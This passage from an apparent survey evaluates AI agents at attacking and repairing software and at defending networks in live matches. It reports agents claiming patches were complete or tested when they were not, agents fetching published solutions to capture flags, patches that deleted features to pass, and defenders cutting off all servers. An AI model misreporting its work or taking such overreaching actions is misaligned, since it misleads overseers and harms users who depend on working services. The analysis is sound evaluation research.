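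Many evasion attacks only add content, because removing anything might break the malware. Herzog and colleagues defend against them with a detector whose score can never fall when an app gains features. If S is the app's set of features and o is anything the attacker adds, then

score(S with o added) ≥ score(S)

Mathematicians call a function with this property monotone. Most detectors aren't monotone because they add up evidence both for and against an app being malicious. Suppose an app has two suspicious features worth 3 and 2 points, and the threshold is 4. Adding four harmless features worth −1 each lowers the total from 5 to 1, and the app passes.

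MalSets, the detector in *More Is Never Less*, measures every feature on 200 scales and keeps only the highest value on each. Added features can raise these values but never lower them. The final score is a weighted sum of the 200 values, with no negative weights. Keeping only the highest values and excluding negative weights are both necessary. When negative weights were allowed, a white-box attack evaded the detector 96.5 percent of the time by raising values that counted as signs of harmlessness. With negative weights excluded, all five attacks tested failed every time, because adding features could not lower the score.

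The drawback is that MalSets can't use any evidence that an app is harmless, whether or not an attacker put it there. Its F1 was 38.4, compared with 48.1 for the same design without the restriction. Making an older detector monotone reduced its F1 far more, from 37.5 to 13.1. MalSets still outperformed 10 of the 12 existing detectors in the comparison on unaltered apps.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much malware attackers alter. Herzog and colleagues ran a test in which every malicious app was altered and analysts labelled 400 apps a month. The unrestricted detector's F1 fell from 48.1 without attacks to 36.7, or to 30.3 when the attackers also tried to avoid the analysts' attention. Assuming F1 falls in a straight line as attackers alter more malware, these results suggest that MalSets becomes the better choice once they alter roughly 85 percent of it, or 55 percent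 if they also try to avoid the analysts. Without analysts to label altered apps, these thresholds would probably be much lower.

Herzog and colleagues note that MalSets doesn't prevent poisoning. It also doesn't cover attacks that remove or disguise malicious features, which is a serious gap, judging by the antivirus tests. GAMMA, which mainly adds content, got past the commercial products less than 10 percent of the time, while the attack that disguised what was already in the file succeeded 83.8 percent of the time.

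## Comparing attack and repair on the same software flaw

Even a detector that is hard to evade doesn't fix the flaws in the software it protects. AI agents can now write both exploits and repairs for such flaws. To test which they do better, a paired design gives the same AI system the same flaw twice, once to exploit and once to repair. Comparing an exploit score from one benchmark with a repair score from another is less reliable, because one set of flaws may be easier.

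### The repair-minus-attack measure

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses paired tasks built from 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. One flaw, in the AI developer platform Lunary, let a user delete someone else's project because the code never checked for permission.

The attacking agent received details of the flaw, a login and the ID of another user's project. It succeeded if its exploit deleted the project from the database but failed on a repaired copy of Lunary. The repairing agent had to change the code so that a prepared exploit no longer worked but tests of Lunary's ordinary functions, such as registering users, still passed. One agent did this by restricting the delete command to projects belonging to the user's own organisation.

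The repair-minus-attack measure is the repair success rate minus the attack success rate. Flaws on which the agent succeeds in both roles, or in neither, cancel out:

difference = (flaws only repaired − flaws only exploited) / all flaws

In a hypothetical test of 100 flaws, an agent both exploits and repairs 60, only exploits 25, only repairs 10 and does neither for 5. Its attack rate is 85 percent and its repair rate is 70 percent. The repair rate minus the attack rate is (10 − 25)/100, or −15 percentage points.

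Success means different things in the two roles, though. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *CWE-bench* that a working exploit is itself proof that the attack succeeded. A repair has to stop every exploit of the flaw, including those nobody has tried, and leave the program working, so testing it against a single exploit is too lenient.

Scoring can also be too easy on the attacker. Many benchmarks count a crash as a successful attack, whereas a real intruder usually wants to read files or run commands. *ExploitGym* (2026) requires the agent to start from the initial flaw and achieve a concrete harm of that kind. This can be much harder than triggering the flaw. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 test environments built around known flaws, Anthropic found that every language model could reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress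 towards a stronger exploit.

### 209 disclosed flaws

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) ran the largest paired comparison described here. They tested three systems, each a model with its harness, on 209 publicly known memory-safety flaws, which are errors that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. The systems received the same crash report whether they were attacking or repairing a flaw. An attack passed if it reproduced the visible signs of the exploit, and a repair passed if the patched program compiled and those signs disappeared.

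| System | Exploited | Repaired | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 | −18.0 to −5.0 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 | −38.0 to −6.8 |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 | −1.8 to +15.1 |

The intervals account for the flaws coming from only 46 repositories, or software projects. Flaws in the same project tend to resemble one another, so the 209 flaws provide less information than 209 unrelated ones would. Heldt and colleagues repeatedly drew 46 repositories at random, with repeats allowed, and kept each project's flaws together. This widened the interval for Opus 4.7 from between −30.8 and −13.9 to between −38.0 and −6.8. The two negative differences remain statistically significant, but the positive one could be due to chance.

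GPT-5.3-Codex repaired three fewer flaws than GPT-5.5. Its difference is higher only because it exploited 40 fewer, so a positive difference does not show that it is the best defender.

Repairs here could pass without a functionality test, so a patch that disabled the affected feature could count as a success. Adding such a test could only lower the repair counts, which would shift all three differences further in attack's favour.

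The averages also hide differences between types of flaw. Twenty of the flaws were use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 but repaired only 11, so its repair rate was 45 percentage points below its exploit rate. GPT-5.5 exploited 17 and repaired 15, while GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 14 and repaired 14. On 30 flaws that let a program write outside its allotted memory, repairs ranged from 18 for Opus 4.7 to 29 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Another AI model assigned the flaws to types, and 121 of its labels had no second review, so the results for smaller groups call for some caution.

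### Five nonpublic environments

Publicly known flaws often have published exploits and fixes, which a model may have seen in training. Heldt and colleagues therefore also used five nonpublic software environments. Four used flaws they had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately and for which developers hadn't yet released a fix. The fifth was a protocol variant they constructed. Agents could earn partial credit between 0 and 1 for either attack or repair, and a repair also had to preserve the program's functions.

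| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENV-A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| ENV-B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| ENV-C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| ENV-D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| ENV-D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Repair scored higher in two environments and attack in three. The average difference is −0.164, but none of the five individual differences is very close to it. In ENV-C and ENV-D0, none of the seven systems earned any credit for a repair.

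The systems disagree just as much. In the next table, the differences come from unrounded scores.

| System | Attack score | Repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 0.600 | 0.217 | −0.383 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.133 | 0.233 | +0.100 |
| Codex with Daybreak Blue | 0.133 | 0.200 | +0.067 |
| OpenCode with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.044 | 0.217 | +0.172 |
| OpenCode with Kimi K3 | 0.519 | 0.130 | −0.389 |
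| OpenCode with Qwen3.8 Max | 0.533 | 0.000 | −0.533 |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 0.593 | 0.315 | −0.278 |

(Daybreak Blue is an access programme for security work, not a model name.)

The sign of the difference in the last column depends almost entirely on the attack score. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same repair score, yet one appears to favour attackers heavily and the other to favour defenders. GLM-5.3 has the highest repair score of the seven models, but its difference is still negative. A model that declined to write exploits would appear to favour defenders even if it repaired flaws no better than the others, so the difference is only useful alongside the two scores it comes from.

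Some tasks came with hints about where in the source code to look. The hints raised the average repair score by 0.111 in ENV-A and ENV-B and by 0.188 in ENV-D1, but made no difference in the other two environments. In a separate experiment with GPT-6 Sol, hints improved one of nine repair scores and left the other eight unchanged. Of seven attacks, one improved with a hint and two got worse. Replacing generic instructions for reviewing the work with structured ones also improved only one of nine repairs.

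The GPT-6 Sol experiment shows how much such averages can depend on one environment. Over 15 pairs, repair led attack by 0.067, but without the three pairs from ENV-A, attack led by 0.167. In two further environments with cryptographic tasks, repair led by 0.596 and 0.204. Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well enough to check, so the five environments aren't a random sample, and we can't infer much about software in general from either the count of three against two or the average.

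### After the first exploit fails

Heldt and colleagues also looked for residual vulnerabilities, meaning ways to attack that remain after the original exploit stops working. They examined testing intervals in which the software did not change and the original exploit had already failed. At least one other exploit worked in 92 of 524 intervals (17.6 percent), so one blocked exploit does not prove a repair. This figure isn't the failure rate of finished patches, because some intervals covered unfinished work and many came from the same runs.

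*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, which runs programs written in Ruby. Its compiler sometimes failed to pack a long list of arguments into an array, and the program crashed later when another component tried to read that array. The human developers fixed the compiler. An agent instead added a check at the point of the crash. This stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still produced the wrong code, and similar operations could still trigger the flaw through other routines.

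PatchBench contains 213 tasks of this sort, in which the repair belongs outside the functions listed in the crash report. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.2 percent of tasks and all the related crashing inputs in 81.7 percent. In 59.2 percent, it stopped them all without changing the program's proper behaviour. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $15 per task increased this last figure to 61.5 percent, and spending more did not raise it further. About half of the patches that stopped the original crash but failed the fuller test were local checks like the one in mruby. Another agent prevented an overflow by deleting the feature that contained it.

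Human developers leave gaps too. Work on *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws, uncovered 18 past patches that were incomplete.

A real attacker can also read the patch, which often shows where the flaw was. Heldt and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol agents take turns in the five nonpublic environments, and the software carried over from one round to the next. The attacker saw the defender's patch, and the defender saw the attacker's exploits. The defender moved first and changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them.

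An attacker "win" includes rounds in which the defender's patch didn't compile or broke the program. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one, a test confirmed that the original exploit had stopped working, but the attacker read the patch and a later attack succeeded. The 115 wins therefore show that the defender rarely produced a complete repair, but not how often an attacker got around a good one. The rounds were also part of continuing sessions, so one agent stuck on a bad idea could lose many times in a row.

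Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for outside tests. Heldt and colleagues audited 65 records sampled from 1,353, comparing what agents claimed with their scores. Of 12 nonpublic repairs that an agent described as complete, nine earned less than full marks, as did one of five on the cryptographic tasks. In ten nonpublic records, an agent reported that both security and functionality checks had passed, but seven of these earned less than full marks. The samples are small, and Heldt and colleagues don't infer deliberate deception. But in *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) also saw agents claim that patches were successful without checking them.

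### The AI Cyber Challenge

In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven systems searched open-source programs for flaws and repaired them without human help. The final ran for about 143 hours, and most of the flaws were written for the contest. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average.

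Those totals combine all seven systems. The winner, Atlantis, found 43 flaws and repaired 31 correctly, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025). The systems also found real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. DARPA initially announced 18 of these, with 11 patches. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the competition, counts 25, of which the systems patched 12.

The difference between the 54 flaws found and the 43 repaired doesn't measure how attack compares with repair. To find a flaw, a system only had to submit an input that triggered it, without breaking into anything, and most of the systems attempted a repair only after they had such an input. The scoring also favoured repair, with up to 6 points for a patch and 2 for a triggering input.

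DARPA gave the cost as about $152 per task, but this is not the price of a patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the figure covers any successful submission, including a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. The seven teams spent about $359,000 on computing and language models, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they repaired, although that includes a lot of duplicated work. Atlantis alone spent $103,300, or about $3,300 for each of its 31 correct repairs, including the cost of searching for flaws. Neither per-repair figure includes the two years of engineering beforehand.

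The final ranking is a poor measure of skill at repair. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether the systems kept running. Two strong competitors stalled partway through, probably because one program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled.

Zhang, Park and colleagues also gave Claude Code inputs that triggered the planted flaws and asked it for patches. Fifty-three of its patches passed every automatic test, but experts judged 20 of those to be wrong. One flaw let an archive write files outside its own folder, and a patch for it stopped the attack but also changed where the archive's legitimate links pointed. Among the more accurate competition systems, 16 to 21 percent of patches were wrong.

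General-purpose agents have since overtaken these specialised systems. Shen and colleagues reran the top three on PatchBench with 2026 models. Atlantis solved 48.4 percent, Buttercup 42.7 percent and RoboDuck 29.6 percent, all below Codex's 59.2 percent. Parts of Atlantis follow fixed workflows designed for weaker models, and one of its components can change only one function per patch.

### How information and harness change the result

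When *SEC-bench* was released in 2025, the best agents triggered 18.0 percent of its flaws and repaired 34.0 percent. Shen and colleagues report that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3 percent of the repair tasks in a larger version from 2026. That version still accepts a patch if it stops the one supplied input from causing a crash, so the score is weak evidence of how many repairs are complete. The successor, *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), focuses on finding bugs in large, complex software.

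In CyberGym-E2E, the three newer models tested succeeded more often at repair than at attack, but they had more information for repair. Given a crashing input and the crash log, they repaired 83.0 to 87.1 percent of 920 flaws. Given only the code, they had to search projects with a median of 613,000 lines, and they found and triggered a flaw in 39.7 to 67.9 percent of cases. When Heldt and colleagues gave both roles the same crash report, two of their three systems did better at attack.

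Removing the $10 spending limit raised Opus 4.6's success rate at finding and triggering flaws from 39.7 to 66.3 percent but hardly changed its repair rate, so its apparent advantage in repair shrank from 44.4 to 19.5 percentage points.

In BountyBench, changing the harness was enough to change whether an agent did better at attack or repair. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited 57.5 percent of the flaws and repaired 87.5 percent. The "Thinking" version of the same model, in a simple harness that only ran typed commands, exploited 67.5 percent and repaired at most 60 percent. Claude Code's editing tools may explain the difference, since they help more with changing a program than with attacking one. The published BountyBench scores all come from 2025 models, so they are better evidence about harnesses than about what agents can do now.

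CWE-bench gives agents a real program to repair and a description of the likely threats, but no hint about the type, location or number of flaws. Of the eleven systems tested in late 2026, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 did best, repairing 67.1 percent of 250 tasks at $1.85 per attempt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repaired 57.6 percent at 4 cents per attempt. These results are impressive for unguided repair, but CWE-bench doesn't test attacks, so they can't show whether the same systems would have been even better at exploiting the flaws than at repairing them.

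### Setting up a fair comparison

A tester needs flaws whose solutions the models haven't seen. On SEC-bench, Shen and colleagues found that about 25 percent of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own, compared with 11 percent when a model worked without an agent harness. They take this as evidence of memorisation, but agents with access to the whole program may also work out the same small fix themselves more often. Shi and colleagues compared flaws disclosed before and after the models' training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference in success. But GPT-5.2 succeeded on 21.7 percent of the earlier flaws and 13.0 percent of the later ones, so their test may have been too small to detect a real effect.

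It seems sensible to test models on flaws whose answers they are unlikely to have learned in training. Heldt and colleagues used private flaws. PatchBench moves old flaws into newer versions of a program and rewrites the surrounding code, while CWE-bench inserts new flaws and keeps 150 of its tasks secret. A private flaw might still have appeared in training data, but a model is much less likely to have learned the answer.

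In a paired comparison of attack and repair, both roles should get the same model, harness, information and budget. The tester should count refusals separately from failed attempts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if the model's provider blocks the request. That is reasonable for someone choosing a product, but here it could make a restricted attacker look incompetent.

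Automatic graders need testing before anyone relies on them. Heldt and colleagues ran the checks for one task on the flawed program, a reference repair, an agent's patch and a deliberately broken version. Seven checks passed on the broken version, presumably because a program that does nothing cannot trigger a check for forbidden behaviour, but a separate check caught it. For CWE-bench, panels of AI judges examined patches, and people reviewed the cases where the judges and the automatic grader disagreed. Some graders had accepted incomplete repairs, while others had rejected good ones that differed from the expected fix. The judges' findings helped improve the graders but did not count towards the final scores.

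Functionality tests should cover the code near the flaw, which a project's own tests may miss. PatchBench also runs harmless inputs through the agent's patched version and a reference repair, and compares the outputs. Without this comparison, the share of tasks counted as solved rose by 8.1 percentage points on average. Shen and colleagues inspected the 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found them all wrong. Defenders repairing a new flaw have no reference repair. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) instead compares the patched program with the original flawed one on inputs that don't cause a crash. A correct patch should usually leave those results unchanged.

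Fuzzing can generate variations on the original exploit for the first follow-up attacks. PatchBench's more targeted method produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw in ten minutes. Even so, manual review found that 7.1 percent of the Codex patches that passed every test still left part of the underlying flaw in place. An attacker that reads the patch is a harder test. The tester should record whether each attacker win came from a new exploit or from a patch that broke the program, because the 115 wins reported by Heldt and colleagues are hard to interpret without that information.

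Opus 5.5's score on CWE-bench rises from 67.1 to 79.2 percent when it gets four attempts per task and a task counts as solved if any attempt passes. An attacker can use four attempts this way because it can see which exploit worked. But a defender with four candidate patches has to choose one without access to the benchmark's hidden grader, so its real success rate depends on how good its own tests are.

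## Running live matches between attacking and defending agents

In a live match, the attacking and defending agents act at the same time on running machines. A defender can block a way in before the attacker finds it, an attacker can break in while the defender is still reading configuration files, and either can crash the service by accident. The organiser has to choose a network, set the rules and time limit, score both sides, measure how the attacker performs without a defender, repeat the match, and keep the agents inside the test environment.

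Most of the evidence comes from two experiments. *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 attack/defence matches in which Claude Sonnet 4 played every role. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on larger networks, first without a defender and then with one.

Many of both papers' authors work at Alias Robotics, as with Generative Cut-the-Rope. The company makes the harness and alias2-mini, a small model that defended in the second experiment. Three of the second paper's nine authors work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the paper's most realistic networks. The paper declares no competing interests.

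### Choosing the network

Balassone and colleagues ran their matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. Each team had one Linux machine, identical to its opponent's, so there was no network to move through and the matches mostly tested breaking in and patching. The paper reports 20 different machines with three repeats, but its results list 19, four of them used twice.

Hack The Box doesn't publish a list of each machine's flaws, so when an attack failed, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the defender had stopped it or the attacker had missed the flaw. They also couldn't work out what share of the flaws a defender had patched. Organisers need a network with known flaws to interpret the results.

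But agents shouldn't be able to look those flaws up. In one of the undefended tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a team of attacking agents collected 19 of the 27 flags in Dante, a Hack The Box lab. The researchers could verify only 14 of the flags as legitimate after finding that the agents had retrieved solutions published online.

A good test network also needs simulated users, as in the experiment by Nyberg and colleagues. Without them, a defender can cut off a server and nobody appears to be affected.

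### What each side may see and do

In the Hack The Box matches, the defender started with an administrator's login to its own machine, while the attacker had only its target's network address. The defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* had an even bigger advantage on the commercial networks, where they had a map of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call this realistic, since defenders know their own networks and attackers have to explore them. That seems reasonable, although many real organisations know their networks less well than these agents did. But the unequal access makes it hard to use the results to answer Balassone and colleagues' question of whether AI is inherently better at attack or defence. They suggest that language models may be better at recognising known patterns than at inventing attacks. Their experiment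 can't test this explanation, because a defender with full access might patch more often than an attacker breaks in even if the model were equally good at both.

The rules should also list which actions are off limits, and the scoring has to penalise them. Balassone and colleagues told their agents not to overload or destroy systems, and the platform deducted points for lost availability. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told the defenders of two networks that keeping services running was critical but didn't score it, and some of those defenders made every server unreachable.

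### Setting the clock

Each Hack The Box match lasted 15 minutes. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that this may have cut off attacks that needed several stages.

Later results suggest that the time limit could matter a lot. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacker running Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, took 22 to 29 minutes to capture its first flag on two undefended networks. After an hour it had all six flags on the smaller network and 20 of 30 on the larger one. With a 15-minute limit, it would have captured none on either network. Defenders on the smaller network needed only 3 to 15 minutes to finish their first round of hardening, so a short match gives them a considerable advantage.

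A single cut-off hides how the result depends on the length of the match. It would be more useful to report when each event happened, including the first break-in, the first alert, the first effective response and any loss of service. Readers could then see who would have won at 15 minutes, an hour or a day.

Defenders on the commercial networks also had a 30-minute head start. This is arguably too long, because real defenders don't know when an attack will begin, or too short, because they have had months to prepare. Organisers could settle the question for their own network by trying several head starts, including none.

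The computing budget matters as well as the time. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing budget added about the same amount of progress, and the study found no plateau. An organiser who gives the attacker a much larger budget than the defender may mostly be measuring that difference.

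### Scoring both sides

Hack The Box gave 100 points for a flag that an ordinary user could read, 200 for one that required administrator access, and up to 200 for keeping services available. A team that did nothing could therefore score 200 as long as its services stayed up, even if its opponent broke in.

Of the 46 team deployments (23 matches with two teams each), 24 scored exactly 200, 17 scored less and five scored more. The Cyber Grand Challenge had the same problem, with most finalists scoring less than an idle machine would have.

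Twelve matches ended in a draw, and availability decided 10 of the 11 wins. Balassone and colleagues attribute three wins to captured flags, but in two of those, each team had captured one flag and the winner was ahead only on availability.

The researchers therefore used their own measures of success, read from the agents' logs:

| Result | Teams out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gained initial access to the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
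| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| Patched a flaw, kept full availability and had no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence looks almost twice as successful as attack by the loosest measure, but this lead disappears when defenders must also keep their services running. Balassone and colleagues conclude that agents were about equally good at both roles under realistic conditions, and that this challenges claims that AI favours attackers.

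The claim about availability is well supported. Fourteen of the 25 teams that patched a flaw lost availability points, compared with 7 of the 21 that didn't. Defenders often changed things unrelated to the flaw, such as remote login settings.

The comparison between attack and defence is much weaker. Patching one flaw counts as a success even if the attacker gets in through another. Intruders entered 8 of the 25 patched machines (32 percent) and 5 of the 21 unpatched ones (24 percent). Machines whose flaws were easy to find were probably easier both to patch and to enter, and some intruders may have entered before the patch, so these figures don't show that patching helped the attacker.

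A fairer comparison uses the seven matches in which only one team patched anything, since both teams in each match had the same machine. Intruders entered four of the seven patched machines and four of the seven unpatched ones. The patching team had lower availability in four of these matches and higher in one. Seven matches are too few to settle much, but they show no sign that the patches kept anyone out.

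The strictest measure has the opposite problem. It counts a team as a failure if it patched nothing, even when its services ran perfectly and nobody broke in. This happened to eleven teams. Adding them to the seven in the table gives 18 of 46 teams, or 39 percent, with the result a machine's owner would want.

If defence counts as successful whenever the opponent fails to get in, it succeeded in 33 of 46 cases, or 72 percent. Some of those defenders did nothing useful and succeeded only because their opponents failed. The same matches can give a defensive success rate of 15, 24, 39, 54 or 72 percent, depending on how success is defined.

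The attack rate also depends on what counts as success. Thirteen teams gained initial access, but only six captured a user's flag and one captured an administrator's. Applying a strict standard to both sides would mean comparing the six teams that captured a user's flag with the seven that met the strictest standard for defence.

People also helped the agents by redirecting defenders that had drifted off task and guiding attackers to another method when a tool kept failing, although the agents didn't always follow the guidance. The paper doesn't report how often people intervened, so the success rates are for agents with some human supervision. The rates also come from a 2025 model, and nobody can rerun the matches on the same platform because Hack The Box closed it in June 2025.

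A better score would report separately how far the attacker got, how long the defender took to notice and respond, and how much service legitimate users lost. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) does something similar for attackers on a live network, giving partial credit for progress and recording behaviour such as repeated attempts. The organiser can still combine the measures into one score, but should test it on a team that shuts everything down and on one that does nothing.

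### Running an undefended baseline

An attacker that fails against a network with a defender might have failed anyway, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues first ran their attacker without one. They report that it succeeded at rates of 41 to 100 percent, and that adding a defender reduced this to between 0 and 55 percent.

The experiments compared three ways of placing defenders on two networks from MHBench, an open-source test platform. In the first, a single agent guarded one machine meant to be a chokepoint that attackers would have to pass through. In the second, every machine had its own agent, with no coordination between them. In the third, one central agent had administrator access to every machine. The table gives the number of flags the attacker captured in an hour, combining the results for the two defending models, Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini.

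| Defence | Network with 6 machines | Network with 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent at a chokepoint | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central agent | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The chokepoints didn't work because attackers could go around them. On the smaller network, the defender secured one of two web servers with the same flaw, and the attacker used the other. On the larger network, the researchers tried guarding one of ten web servers, one of ten employees' machines, and a database that the attacker never reached even without a defender. Cut-the-Rope's rule that a defender should guard a set of nodes that every attack path has to cross would have excluded all three.

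The paper also reports a "defence success" of 33 percent for the agent on the database. This is the share of flags the attacker didn't capture, and it was the same with no defender.

Complete prevention is the most impressive result in the table, but the researchers didn't measure how much it disrupted normal service. On the larger network, the defenders blocked so much incoming traffic that every server became unreachable. This is the "shut everything down" policy from the reinforcement-learning example, and it would fail any test that required working services. On the smaller network, the defenders also used strict firewall rules, and the paper doesn't report whether legitimate users could still connect.

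Cost comparisons have the same weakness. On the larger network, a central agent running Opus 4.6 cost $1.31 and 30 separate agents cost $63, but both setups got their perfect scores by making the servers unreachable.

The two commercial networks are more informative. Scenario A models a technology company, and Scenario B models a healthcare provider and a government agency. Opus 4.6 attacked in every session, and success meant taking full control of a machine.

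| Scenario and defender | Length of session | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|
| A, none (first session) | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| A, none (second session) | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| A, Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| A, alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| B, none (four sessions) | about 48 h in total | 3, 8, 3 and 16 of 15 |
| B, Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| B, alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

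The paper describes Scenario A as having about 20 machines, but calculates the percentage taken from the 13 that the attacker discovered. Using 20 instead would reduce the attacker's best result without a defender from 85 to 55 percent, and the result against Opus 4.6 from 46 to 30 percent. In Scenario B, the network has about 15 machines, but the attacker's count is 16 because it includes machines belonging to a simulated earlier intruder. The text mentions five undefended sessions in Scenario B, while the results list four.

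None of this supports the headline range of 0 to 55 percent. The 55 percent appears to come from dividing the six machines the attacker took against Opus 4.6 in Scenario A by the 11 it took in its better undefended session. Most of the undefended rates use the size of the network as the denominator instead.

The defended range also leaves out the least successful defences. Attackers captured 67 percent of the flags on the small network with a chokepoint defender, and 60 to 70 percent on the larger one. In Scenario A, they took 85 percent of the discovered machines against alias2-mini. With all the defended runs included, the range is 0 to 85 percent. The lower end of the undefended range is misleading too, because 41 percent combines the results for eight MHBench networks, and the attacker captured only 32 percent of the flags on one of them.

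### How the defenders won and lost

In Scenario A, Opus 4.6 changed every password in the company's central account system and blocked thousands of login attempts, but it left the default passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker logged into these tools and found a record of the defender's commands, which included one of the new administrator passwords. The attacker used that password to take over the account system.

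Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the defender tripled the time to compromise, from about 4 to 12 hours, and reduced the number of machines taken by 45 percent. The defender probably slowed the attacker down, since changing the passwords made the attacker look for new ones. But the timings don't establish that the time tripled, because the attacker had already copied the account system's password data after about four and a half hours, and 12 hours is the length of the whole session.

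The reduction in machines taken is also uncertain. The attacker also took six machines in the first undefended session, partly because some workstations crashed. Nobody can tell from one defended session how much of the reduction came from the defender.

alias2-mini noticed the attacker in Scenario A after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. The paper calls this ten times faster, although those times give a factor of six. alias2-mini also removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 had missed. It then used 66 agents in parallel, mostly on the wrong tasks, and changed none of the important passwords.

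About four hours in, one of the defender's agents disabled password logins on the defender's computer without first setting up another way to log in, which locked the defender out for the rest of the session. The attacker took 11 machines, as many as in its better session without a defender. The defender had detected the attack early, but its response was so poor that this had no visible effect on the result.

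Opus 4.6 did much better in Scenario B. During its head start, it removed existing malicious software and added 17 firewall rules. It detected the attacker 32 minutes after the attack began and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block and never took over a machine.

alias2-mini achieved the same score while doing almost nothing useful, so the score isn't strong evidence for the defender. alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack. The attacker failed because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

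In Scenario B, the attacker could fail for more than four hours even with no effective opposition. It captured only three machines in two of the four undefended sessions, and it needed about 48 hours in total to take over the whole network. The defended sessions each lasted less than seven hours. The detailed logs show that Opus 4.6 blocked this attack, but a score of zero doesn't show how much worse the network would have done without Opus 4.6 defending it.

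The attacker was also unusually easy to detect. It was instructed to move slowly and quietly, yet it scanned networks and guessed passwords so aggressively that it triggered thousands of alerts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a real intruder. A penalty for each alert might encourage quieter attacks, but an agent that doesn't know how to hide will lose points without becoming stealthier.

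### Repeating the match

Language-model agents can act differently each time they face the same network, so a single match is weak evidence. On the commercial networks, each combination of scenario and defending model had one defended session. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that such variation calls for statistical evaluation instead of single runs.

Balassone and colleagues had more matches, but they treated all 46 team deployments as independent. On that assumption, the difference between 25 successful patches and 13 successful break-ins is statistically significant (p = 0.019). They call the assumption conservative because it ignores the pairing between attack and defence on the same machine.

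The pairing can make the test too cautious. But two teams on the same machine also face the same flaws, so their results tend to be similar, and 46 deployments provide less information than 46 unrelated ones would. The repeated machines add to this problem. Circus, Opera and Illogical, three of the four machines that appeared twice, account for 11 of the 12 extra patches that separate defence from attack.

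A simple check is to swap the attack and patching results at random and count how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one, in either direction. This happens about 5 percent of the time when each match is swapped separately, and about 13 percent of the time when all matches on the same machine are swapped together. The early lead for patching is therefore suggestive, but much less secure than the published figure implies.

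The finding of "no significant difference" under stricter rules is even less conclusive. Attack succeeded 13.0 percentage points more often than the strictest kind of defence, with a 95 percent interval from a 3.6-point advantage for defence to a 29.7-point advantage for attack. That interval is consistent with both an equal contest and a large advantage for attackers.

An experiment would need about 150 independent deployments in each role to detect a gap of that size four times out of five. For a given budget, running fewer matches on each of many machines supports general conclusions about machines better than repeating matches on the same few. Repeated matches on one machine are still useful for measuring how consistent the agents are.

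To compare two defenders, organisers should run both against the same attacker on every network, with the same starting information and time limit. Otherwise, an unusually good or bad attack on one day can look like a difference between the defenders. Organisers should also vary the order of the matches and start each one from a clean copy of the network.

### Will these ranges stay hard?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues present defended ranges as a way to keep AI tests useful as models improve. A fixed test can't distinguish between models once they all solve it. They argue that if a defending agent uses the same models as the attacker, both sides will improve together and the test will remain difficult.

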